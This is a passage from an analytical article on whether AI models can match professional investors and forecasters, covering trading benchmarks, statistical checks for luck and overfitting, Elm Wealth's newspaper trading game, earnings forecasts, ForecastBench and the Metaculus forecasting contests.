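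| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5% | +15.5% | −4.7% | 14 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6% | +26.4% | −7.4% | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5% | +17.5% | −13.7% | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3% | +23.6% | −38.5% | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5% | +23.1% | −43.0% | 73 |
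| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5% | +27.5% | −61.9% | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% | 85 |

The parts don't add up to the total return, because the total comes from each model's median run and the parts are averages over all its runs.

Half of the agents beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, and its 0.2% over 27 months is effectively nothing. The small negative alphas are not strong evidence of poor stock selection either. If the stock-specific part of a portfolio's return has a volatility of 10% a year, luck typically moves a 27-month total by about 15 percentage points. By that rough standard, the alphas of the first six agents in the table are indistinguishable from zero, and the last four agents chose stocks badly.

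Those four also traded far more than the others. KTD-Fin charges 0.05% to buy and 0.15% to sell, so a turnover of 100 costs about 10% of the portfolio a year. If the calculation counts fees as part of selection, overtrading explains some of the worst results, as it did in the live contests.

Ordinary price models did at least as well as the language-model agents on the same shares. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 price models on data from before 2024, and 14 beat the index. The best returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, while the best language model returned 85.3% with a ratio of 1.13. The agents' profits were therefore not unusual, though the price models' returns also include style exposure and so do not prove skill.

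### Ninety-one runs on American shares

The agents in rta-bench-1 chose among 56 large American companies. They started with $100,000, made decisions after every fifth market close, and could hold up to ten shares but could not sell short. Wang ran six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B.

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their size. In 2022, when the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, each of the six models, on average, either lost less or made a little money. They had kept more than half of their money in cash, which would have limited any investor's losses that year.

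The alpha from a single run has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach statistical significance. Averaging over all runs gives a more precise estimate of −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%, so agents of this kind are unlikely to have a sizeable positive alpha.

Simple trading rules are harder to beat than the index. A trend-following rule, which buys rising shares and holds them until they stop rising, earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020. In the runs without names, no model averaged more than 8.1% in 2026 or 25.4% in 2020. The choice of companies inflates all the 2020 results, because Wang's list contains today's large companies, including some that became large by doing well after 2020. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have earned 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund.

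This bias can also make trading on news look profitable. In the earnings study, Wang examined 88 combinations of news type and holding period. Fourteen seemed to predict returns when compared with the S&P 500 fund, but only four did when compared with the average of the same 56 shares, about as many as chance would give.

The same study shows how an agent's reasoning can hide a simple bet. Before earnings announcements, the agents considered analysts' expectations, rivals' results and short selling, then mostly bought. Their profits therefore resembled those from buying before every announcement, a strategy that earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, had a higher alpha than the multi-step agent in all ten comparisons, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

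### Repeated runs and random shares

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently each time. In rta-bench-1, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. If the results follow a normal distribution, comparing two models on one run each gives a typical error of about 6.5 points, and ten runs each would reduce that to about 2 points.

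Repeating the test removes only the luck that comes from random variation in the model's answers. All ten runs cover the same year, so if technology shares happened to do well that year, every run that favoured them benefited.

Comparing each trade with random ones deals with part of that problem. If an agent bought a bank's shares, for example, Wang replaced them with shares of another financial company chosen at random from the list, keeping the day and direction of the trade. Repeating this 1,000 times for every decision shows what the agent would have earned if it had chosen the industry and the day but not the company. An agent without skill should land at the 50th percentile on average, and the actual average was the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile, and nearly as many, six, were below the 5th. A similar comparison for whole portfolios gave an average at the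 48th percentile.

This test doesn't measure skill at choosing industries. When Wang drew replacement shares from any industry, the portfolios' average percentile was 55, which is consistent with a small amount of that skill.

Another check is to remove the information that is supposed to produce the profit. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded without headlines, and then with headlines about the wrong companies. Their returns were 0.3 points lower on average without headlines and 2.2 points lower with the wrong ones, but both differences are within the margin of error. The agents had cited news in 29% of their decisions and preferred shares with good news, but there is no clear sign that reading it helped.

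### Trying many strategies

All of these checks can fail if a researcher tries hundreds of strategies and reports the best. Dehkordi and colleagues kept a log of every attempt and had made 545 by the time they evaluated their main strategies. The best of 545 worthless, independent strategies would typically reach a t-statistic of about 3, which corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4 over a seven-month test. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for this by estimating the probability that a strategy is really better than the best result luck would probably produce in the same number of attempts. The highest probability for any of the main strategies was 2.4%.

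Dehkordi and colleagues also locked away the 2026 results until they had settled their plan. They stored a digital fingerprint of the plan and the code, which would reveal any later change. Their own model, Laya-Fin, had seemed promising on the last quarter of 2025, when its predictions had an average daily correlation of 0.065 with the day's price moves. On the 2026 data, the correlation was 0.020, too small to distinguish from luck.

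They then showed how misleading a search can be. Of 75 combinations of model and market condition, eight had worked in both of the last two quarters of 2025, but five of those reversed direction in 2026. Trading strategies based on the eight had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 on the data used to choose them, but all lost money after costs in 2026.

Choosing favourable test questions has a similar effect. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that a model trained to forecast stock prices scored 54.23 on 130 tasks that had passed a test of predictability, but 35.17 on all 412 candidate tasks, from March to June 2026. The lower score was still the best of six systems, so selection explains only part of the original result. A smaller version fell from 46.52 to 25.91, below the score of a simple rule that follows recent price movements.

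### Agents with more information

Stronger or better-equipped agents could do better than those in the two main benchmarks. Wang tested small and mid-size models. Zhu and colleagues used larger ones, but neither benchmark includes the strongest models of December 2026. KTD-Fin's agents received only price data. Those in rta-bench-1 received prices and at most three recent headlines per share, and answered each prompt once, without tools or long-term memory. Both benchmarks cover large companies, whose prices react quickly to news.

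Hiding names can also remove legitimate knowledge. A professional who saw a company only as "asset_0006" could not use what they knew about its managers or products. Wang had agents choose among shares that had just fallen on bad news, and showing the names improved Claude Haiku 4.5's choices by 2.4 percentage points over 20 days. These events came after the model's cutoff, so it can't have remembered the outcomes, but general knowledge of the companies may have helped. The improvement could also be luck, because Wang compared four models.

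Some small positive results disappear only after trading costs. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines in rta-bench-1 slightly predicted the next day's returns, with a rank correlation of 0.021 and a t-statistic of 2.5. But 82% of the top-rated shares changed every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would have eliminated the profit. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) had four models develop strategies for Chinese shares. Their portfolios beat the index by 6.6% to 10.1% a year in 2024 and 2025 before costs. After a cost of 0.1% per trade, their excess return was −0.5% to 1.7% a year, which still includes returns from style exposure.

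The most promising result comes from an agent that could search the web. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) used the latest version of a leading American model, which they do not name, to rate about 1,000 large companies every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026. The model searched for information after the market closed and rated each share from −5 to +5 before the next open. A portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares, bought at the open and held until the following open, gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index of all the companies. After adjusting for six factors, the portfolio's alpha was 0.184% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46.

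This result passes the timing and memory checks because the model made every prediction before the outcome existed. It also passes a stricter exposure check than rta-bench-1's. Trading costs are less certain. Chen and Pu estimate them at less than a tenth of the alpha, but at rta-bench-1's basic charge of 5 basis points per trade, an agent that replaced all its holdings every day would pay 10 of the 18.4 basis points it earned.

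Luck is harder to rule out. The alpha appears only among the top-rated shares, and across all the companies the ratings had almost no correlation with the next day's return. Chen and Pu suggest, plausibly, that good news is easier to recognise online because companies try to obscure bad news. But testing portfolios of different sizes could also produce one good result by chance. Among ten independent portfolios with no true alpha, the chance that at least one would reach a t-statistic of 2.46 is about 7%. The top-rated shares also did well when the model rated them for a week or a month ahead, but this adds little evidence because those ratings have correlations of 0.97 and 0.91 with the daily ones. The portfolio also holds more of the larger companies, so a few very large ones may have produced much of the gain.

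Anyone with the daily ratings could test these explanations by fixing the portfolio rule in advance and applying it only to ratings made after January 2026. If the true alpha is as large as the first estimate and volatility stays the same, another nine months of returns should again give a t-statistic of about 2.5.

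## Comparing AI with professional investors on the same task

Alpha measures an agent's performance against the market, and most professionals have little or none either. Testing whether AI matches them requires giving both the same task. They need the same information, since an analyst who published a forecast three weeks ago had less to work with than a model forecasting today. They also need the same objective. A fund manager who must stay close to an index and would lose clients after one bad year is doing a different job from an agent told to make as much money as possible. Stakes matter too, because people take more risks with play money than with their savings. A model has no savings, so its instructions must specify how heavily to weigh losses.

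### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

One of the closest attempts at this comparison is Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (June 2026). Elm Wealth, an American asset manager, had four language models play a game it had devised for people two years earlier. The player sees the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day before publication, with mentions of market moves blacked out, and bets on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds. The player can use borrowed money. Wednesday's front page reports Tuesday's events, so the player bets at Monday's closing prices and wins or loses according to Tuesday's. The game covers 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. Elm Wealth picked them at random from the more volatile half of all days, including some with employment reports or announcements by the American central bank.

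The first players were 120 adults with financial training, who each received $50 of real money. On average they broke even, and about one in six lost everything. Five professionals who bet on interest rates, share indices and the like did much better, turning $1 million into an average of $2.3 million. They included the head of trading at a large American bank and the founder of a large hedge fund. (Advisor Perspectives, which reprinted the article in August, gives the number as six but lists the same five jobs.)

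Each model played ten rounds, starting with $1 million. Elm Wealth told it to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American investor who had a pension to cover basic needs but whose entire financial wealth was at stake. The models received the text of each page and no market data. The Sharpe ratios in the table are daily, so they are far lower than annual ones.

| Model | Average final wealth | Bets in the right direction | Daily Sharpe ratio |
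|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.59 million | 60.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | $1.47 million | 54.3% | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 Fast | $0.97 million | 48.8% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.49 million | 42.3% | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high reasoning | $3.34 million | 67.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | $2.76 million | 62.6% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high reasoning | $0.53 million | 55.3% | 0.16 |

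Elm Wealth concluded that the professionals guessed the direction of markets about as well as Claude and ChatGPT. Grok and the smaller Gemini model were wrong more often than right but had positive Sharpe ratios, because they made more on their good bets than they lost on their bad ones.

The basic models also played against visitors to Elm Wealth's website, in about 200 sessions. Claude finished with more money than the human player in 76% of them, ChatGPT in 63%, Grok in 51% and Gemini in 43%. The visitors are a weak standard because their bets averaged 30 times their imaginary money, and about 20% of them went bust. If a bet of that size is entirely on shares, a 3.4% move in the wrong direction wipes out the account.

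### How much to bet

Final wealth depends on the size of the bets as well as their direction. Elm Wealth judged size with a rule called the Merton share. Suppose a player's Sharpe ratio is S, and the bets are large enough to give daily returns a volatility of v. The average return is then S × v. An investor who dislikes risk subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the volatility, so the bets are worth

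S × v − γ × v² / 2,

where γ (gamma) is the investor's risk aversion. Doubling the bets doubles the first term but quadruples the second. The value is highest at

v = S / γ.

Elm Wealth puts a typical wealthy investor's risk aversion between 2 and 4. For that range, a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.3, about what Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved, supports a daily volatility between 0.3 / 4 and 0.3 / 2, or 7.5% to 15%. Claude's was 33%. At that volatility, the penalty for risk exceeds the average return throughout Elm Wealth's range. By this formula, the investor Claude was supposed to represent would have been better off not playing, even though Claude more than doubled the money.

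Bets can also be so large that a player with a positive average return goes broke. Imagine a game in which each day brings a gain of 60% or a loss of 50%, with equal chances. The average return is +5% a day. But one gain and one loss together turn $100 into $160 and then $80, and after seven of each $1 million has become about $210,000. A useful approximation for the rate at which money compounds is

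average return − variance / 2,

where the variance is the volatility squared. Here the volatility is 55%, which gives 0.05 − 0.55² / 2, or about −10% a day. This is the earlier formula with a risk aversion of 1, the setting for somebody who cares only about long-run growth. Gamblers know that special case as the Kelly criterion.

Gemini 2.5 Pro played a game much like this one. Its average daily return was 8.3% and its volatility was 53.3%, so its money compounded at about 0.083 − 0.533² / 2, or −6% a day. At that rate it would have lost around 60% over 15 days, and it actually lost 47%. Elm Wealth calculates that the smaller Gemini would have made a small profit if it had bet 90% less, and that Grok would have finished with $1.27 million if it had bet 60% less.

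When Elm Wealth gave all four models a game with a biased coin, they explained the Kelly criterion well, but they did not apply it to shares and bonds. Elm Wealth then told the high-reasoning models and Grok's standard version to read *The Missing Billionaires*, a book on investment sizing by the firm's founder and its chief executive, before playing again. The next table gives each model's actual daily volatility, followed in brackets by the range that its Sharpe ratio supports.

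| Model | Basic | High reasoning | After the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 33% (8–16%) | 20% (13–25%) | 5% (12–24%) |
| ChatGPT | 19% (5–11%) | 27% (9–17%) | 4% (8–16%) |
| Gemini | 39% (0.5–1%) | 53% (4–8%) | 10% (6–11%) |
| Grok | 35% (3–6%) | | 6% (4–7%) |

With the book, all four models made money, from $1.12 million for Grok to $1.37 million for Claude, though they were hardly any better or worse at guessing the direction. Claude and ChatGPT became too cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 had already chosen a sensible size without the book. Bad sizing therefore looks like one of the easier faults to fix, and it is a poor reason to expect AI to take many more years to match professionals.

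### One day in fifteen

The evidence that models can read the news as well as a professional is much weaker than the wealth figures suggest. Elm Wealth published the basic models' average bets for each day, and multiplying those bets by the market moves closely reproduces each result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 53% of its money in the first two days. On the third, shares fell 3.51% and bonds rose 2.74%. Claude had bet 19 times its money against shares and 14 times on bonds, so it gained about 105%. Without that day, Claude would have finished with about $1.27 million and GPT-5 slightly below where it started.

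All four models were on the right side that day. Perhaps the headline was an easy one.

Two bets a day for 15 days make 30 bets, and luck alone typically moves a hit rate over 30 bets by about nine percentage points. Claude Sonnet's 60.7% is well within the range that coin flips would produce. Its Sharpe ratio of 0.31 gives a t-statistic of 1.2 (0.31 × √15), and even Claude Opus reaches only 1.9. The ten rounds add little evidence, since every round used the same 15 days and the models mostly bet the same way each time.

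All the days also fall inside the models' training data, and a model may remember what markets did. Elm Wealth told the models to rely on general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored the written reasoning of all except Grok for signs of cheating. That would catch a model that wrote down the date and the market's move, but probably not one that was influenced by an outcome it half remembered. Any memory was incomplete, because Claude Sonnet bet the wrong way on shares in all ten rounds on both of the first two days. The high-reasoning versions all guessed better than the basic ones, possibly because of better judgement, but the high-reasoning Claude and Gemini models were also larger and may remember more.

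The professionals had probably traded on some of these days, so they may have remembered them too. They played about two years before the models did. They also saw the page itself, while the models saw only extracted text, and Elm Wealth thinks this gave people a modest advantage. There were only five professionals. If four had broken even and the fifth had finished with $7.5 million, the average would still have been $2.3 million. Elm Wealth's June article gives neither their individual results nor their Sharpe ratios, so readers can't tell from it whether they traded better than Claude or just took a different amount of risk.

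A stronger version, which would not cost much, would use front pages published after every model's training cutoff and have the professionals play at the same time, under the same written objective and for real money. If two players' results have a correlation of 0.8, a gap of 0.1 between their daily Sharpe ratios takes about 160 days to reach a t-statistic of 2. A professional could get through 160 front pages in a few sittings, though the organisers would first have to wait for the newspapers to appear. The game would still leave out much of the job, because real traders have to act before they know what tomorrow's paper will report.

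### Forecasting company earnings

Stock analysts leave a better record for comparison because they publish forecasts that can later be checked. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a machine-learning analyst that beat most human analysts at forecasting share prices, well before ChatGPT existed. Its advantage was largest when companies were complex and there was a lot of public information to process. People remained competitive when a forecast required institutional knowledge, such as the nature of a company's intangible assets.

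In the best-known test of a language model, from 2024, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4 companies' financial statements and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 53% to 57%, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The model is now old, and the comparison was narrow. Portrait Analytics objects in *AI vs Humans* that analysts forecast amounts, whereas the test scored only the direction. The human forecasts also came from the consensus, which is the average of the estimates published by analysts at banks and brokers. These analysts often don't want to stray far from what a company's managers have told them to expect.

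That makes the consensus a biased benchmark. FitzGerald (2026), in *Companies Beat Earnings 75.9% of the Time. Analysts Predicted 43.9%*, describes a study by Rabetti, Shao and Zhang. LeCompte's *Prediction Markets Are Better than Humans as Earnings Analysts?* dates the study to April 2026. Companies in the sample beat the consensus 76% of the time, while the analysts' forecasts implied only 44%. The study's main explanation is that companies persuade analysts to lower their forecasts to a number the companies can beat. Analysts go along partly because they need access to managers, and because being wrong alone hurts a career more than being wrong with everyone else. An AI can therefore make more accurate forecasts than the consensus without understanding a company any better than its analysts do.

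The bias matters for Intelligent Alpha's test, in which ChatGPT predicted the direction of earnings estimates correctly 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. If "direction" means whether a company beats or misses the consensus, someone who always answered "beat" would have scored 76% in Rabetti and colleagues' sample. If it means whether analysts will raise or lower their estimates, the score should be compared with that of someone who always gave the more common answer that quarter. No analysts answered the same questions, so we can't tell from the score whether a professional would have done better. Intelligent Alpha's Doug Clinton told Business Standard that results can improve when somebody tells a model that it is showing a bias, so human feedback may account for part of a good score.

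A newer test put the two sides next to each other. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, challenged the start-up Samaya to forecast the third-quarter results of 50 large companies that reported between October 26 and November 5, 2026. Samaya supplied either revenue or earnings per share, whichever mattered more for the company, at least a day before each announcement. Its forecast was closer than Bloomberg's consensus for 40 of the 50. Roberts gives these examples:

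| Company and measure | Samaya | Consensus | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.52 billion | $34.77 billion | $34.31 billion |
| UPS, adjusted earnings per share | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.67 |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.30 billion | $2.18 billion | $2.31 billion |
| Permian Resources, earnings per share | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 |
| Yum Brands, earnings per share | $1.42 | $1.49 | $1.56 |

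Samaya's score of 40 out of 50 is hardly different from what adding a tiny amount to the consensus every time would achieve. That forecast is closer than the consensus whenever a company beats the consensus by more than half the amount added, which at a 76% rate would happen for about 38 companies out of 50. A score of 40 or more would come up only about once in 84,000 attempts if each comparison were a fair coin toss, but the odds weren't even because companies usually beat the consensus.

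The size of the errors is better evidence for Samaya. Roberts found that most of its wins were by a considerable margin, which a tiny adjustment could not achieve, and for Verizon it correctly forecast a figure below the consensus. A fairer test would compare Samaya's average error with that of a consensus corrected for its usual bias. It would also cover more than one quarter and have an outsider choose the companies, since Samaya helped choose these. The consensus may also have been at a disadvantage if it included estimates that analysts had not updated for weeks.

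Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, said the analysts tended to win on very big companies, which are covered by a lot of private research that Samaya had mostly not used. Ten losses are too few to establish a pattern, but this one resembles Cao and colleagues' finding that AI is strongest where information is public and plentiful. In a preliminary paper, Yuhan Ye similarly finds that human analysts gain more than algorithms when the information available about companies improves. If that holds, part of the remaining human advantage comes from access to private research, and giving a model the same research would shrink it.

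Later work from Chicago tested models live, so they could not have remembered the outcomes. According to UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*, Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy tested three leading models on nearly 2,000 earnings announcements in late 2025. The best model explained about 17% of the variation in share-price moves on the day of the announcement, against 5% for the standard measure, which compares earnings with the consensus forecast. The models read each announcement first, so the study tested interpretation rather than forecasting, and it included no human competitors. The results suggest that language models draw much more information from an announcement than the standard measure captures.

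### Rewriting fund managers' portfolios

The most dramatic win over professional investors came from a much older kind of AI. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes a study in which Ed deHaan and colleagues at Stanford and Boston College built a model to improve the portfolios of American share funds. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. It learned from 170 public variables, such as interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' calls with investors. The researchers retrained it every year on all the data up to that point (CXO Advisory, *“Hire” an AI Analyst?*, 2025).

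Each quarter from 1990 to 2020, the model started with the actual holdings of the study's 3,337 funds and sorted the available shares into ten groups by expected performance. Where it could, it replaced a weak holding with a similar but more promising one. It sold the worst holdings and put the money into an index fund. The researchers recorded the difference, then reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings for the next quarter. The average manager had earned $2.8 million of alpha a quarter. The model added $17.1 million to that and beat 93% of managers over the life of their funds. Another version of the study, *The Trading Value of Public Information*, reports that the model added $12.7 million and beat 90%. The estimate depends noticeably on the method, but the model has a large lead in both versions.

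The managers and the model did not have the same tools. Nobody in 1990 could have run this model, and the standard version of the random forest dates from 2001. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, said that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager* (McKenna, 2025) reports that DeHaan called the study a thought experiment about the returns that managers missed because processing public information was expensive. The researchers also chose the 170 variables long after most of the period had ended, when finance journals had already published many of the patterns that had predicted returns. So although the model never saw future prices, its designers knew which kinds of data had turned out to be useful.

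Some of the gain came from picking fewer shares. When the researchers let the model choose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% into index funds. That is a sensible way to run a fund, given the poor record of the median active manager, but it would not help an AI much in competing with the best firms.

Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* reports that a new study overturned a 2023 paper in a leading finance journal, which had claimed that machine learning could pick funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year after costs. The 2023 paper was about choosing funds, not shares, so its failure is not direct evidence about deHaan's result. But that failure is a reason to wait for other researchers to repeat the Stanford study before relying on its numbers.

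Copying a manager is easier than improving on one. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) found that a model could predict the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades. They trained a neural network on rolling five-year windows of data between 1990 and 2023 to predict whether a manager would buy, sell or hold each share over a quarter, according to investingLive's *Bloomberg* (2026). Managers of larger funds in competitive markets were harder to predict.

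The 71% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If managers left 60% of their holdings alone in a typical quarter, a program that always answered "hold" would be right 60% of the time. The trades also differ in value. Selling a little of everything to pay a departing client is easy to predict and earns no profit, while one unexpected purchase may produce most of a year's alpha. Whether a machine could take over the job depends on how much of the managers' profit came from the 29% of decisions that the model got wrong.

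## Forecasting contests between AI and expert forecasters

Forecasting contests avoid some of the problems in comparing AI with fund managers and analysts. AI systems and people answer questions such as whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting. They answer before the outcome is known, so it can't be in a model's training data. One contest can also produce a hundred scored answers in a few months.

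### From a probability to a trade

Forecasters and traders both estimate how likely events are. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a chance of about 50%. If a trader correctly believes the chance is 60%, the contract is worth 60 cents, and buying it for 50 cents gives an expected profit of 10 cents, or 20% of the money spent.

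The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An event that happens counts as 1, an event that doesn't counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a rate cut, which happens, and a 30% chance to a merger, which doesn't. The score is

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

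Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the Kalshi example, the trader's forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the market's 50%. Here, a difference of only 0.01 comes with an expected profit of 20%.

A forecasting contest leaves out most of what a trader does after forming a view. Contestants don't choose how much to bet, and several models failed at this in Elm Wealth's newspaper game. Unlike contestants, traders also need someone to take the other side, who may know more than they do, and they get a worse price as their order grows. Opponents also adapt, and stop offering a contract at 50 cents once somebody keeps buying it. On the other hand, a trader can ignore any question where the price looks right, while a contestant usually loses points for skipping questions.

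Traders also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to bank shares if the central bank cuts rates. In tests around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions.

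### Ten to fifteen years, or one to two

Nate Silver, the statistician known for his election forecasts, predicted on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. Cowen expected it to take one to two years. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described the episode as recent in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 8, 2025), so Cowen's range ran from about autumn 2026 to autumn 2027, and Silver's began around 2035.

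Bastani and colleagues work on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. Every two weeks it gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and inflation expectations. The other half are market questions from four forecasting platforms, such as whether hostilities between India and Pakistan will kill or wound at least 100 uniformed personnel by a certain date. The scoring adjusts for question difficulty, so forecasters who answered different questions can be compared.

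In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extended that trend and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, also thought this would probably happen in 2026, according to *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution.

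AI seems to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than projected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

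"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two sides were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems it was 0.14 to 0.16, so a real human lead over those systems is more plausible.

In September, the newspaper columnist Tim Harford gave later scores in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, with superforecasters at 68.9, the best specialised AI at 68.8 and the general public at 62.8. These figures use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. The gap between superforecasters and the best specialised AI is only about 0.0006 on the Brier score.

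Cowen was therefore much closer than Silver, provided that the human scores are a fair standard. The superforecasters gave their answers once, in July 2024, and today's systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that the Forecasting Research Institute says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although teams that discuss and update do better. This objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells human forecasts. However, as a reader of the institute's October post pointed out, the benchmark favours the humans by comparing one AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one of its members.

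The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. No results had appeared by early December.

### Matching the forecasters without beating the price

A trader has to beat the market price to make a profit, and by that standard the same data look worse for AI. ForecastBench gives its entrants a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5 mostly copied that price, which gives a good benchmark score but would make no profit in a market. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

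*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entries with that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and that none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running 527 tests. The test is slightly harsh because that price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt, though a system with web access could have looked up the newer price.

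ForecastBench also ran its own basic models with and without the market price. On market questions, they scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on the whole the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse.

Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. When each is tested alone, the p-values are 0.004 and 0.017, respectively. Dominus considers this fair because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had scored so well on these same questions. Even a real lead might not be worth much money, since Polymarket is the only one of the four platforms that uses real money.

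The Financial Times ran a smaller test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI was about as accurate as the market and that its written reasons relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment also says superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the bank did cut. But the bank held only about 14 meetings in that time. A trader who buys a $1 contract at 92 cents gains 8 cents when such a forecast is right and loses 92 cents when it is wrong, so one mistake would cancel the gains from more than eleven correct forecasts.

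### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a public Cup three times a year, with about fifty questions each time. A system from Mantic, a British start-up, came fourth in the Cup that ended in January 2026, the best result for an AI at the time, according to *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026). In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third.

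An AI won for the first time in the summer Cup, which ended in September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs came first, second and fifth. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the bots of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on July 2. The autumn Cup is still running and is due to end on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

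Luck strongly influences the results of a fifty-question contest. Preseen's bot came third, but a few months later, partway through the summer, it was around 40th. The people who enter are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison. For the spring 2026 round, described by Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, it chose ten professional forecasters for their record on the site. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, but the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using other questions, then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. On 99 shared questions it calculated

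score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability that each team had given to what actually happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table translates each average score into an example in which the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance.

| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 60% |
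|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
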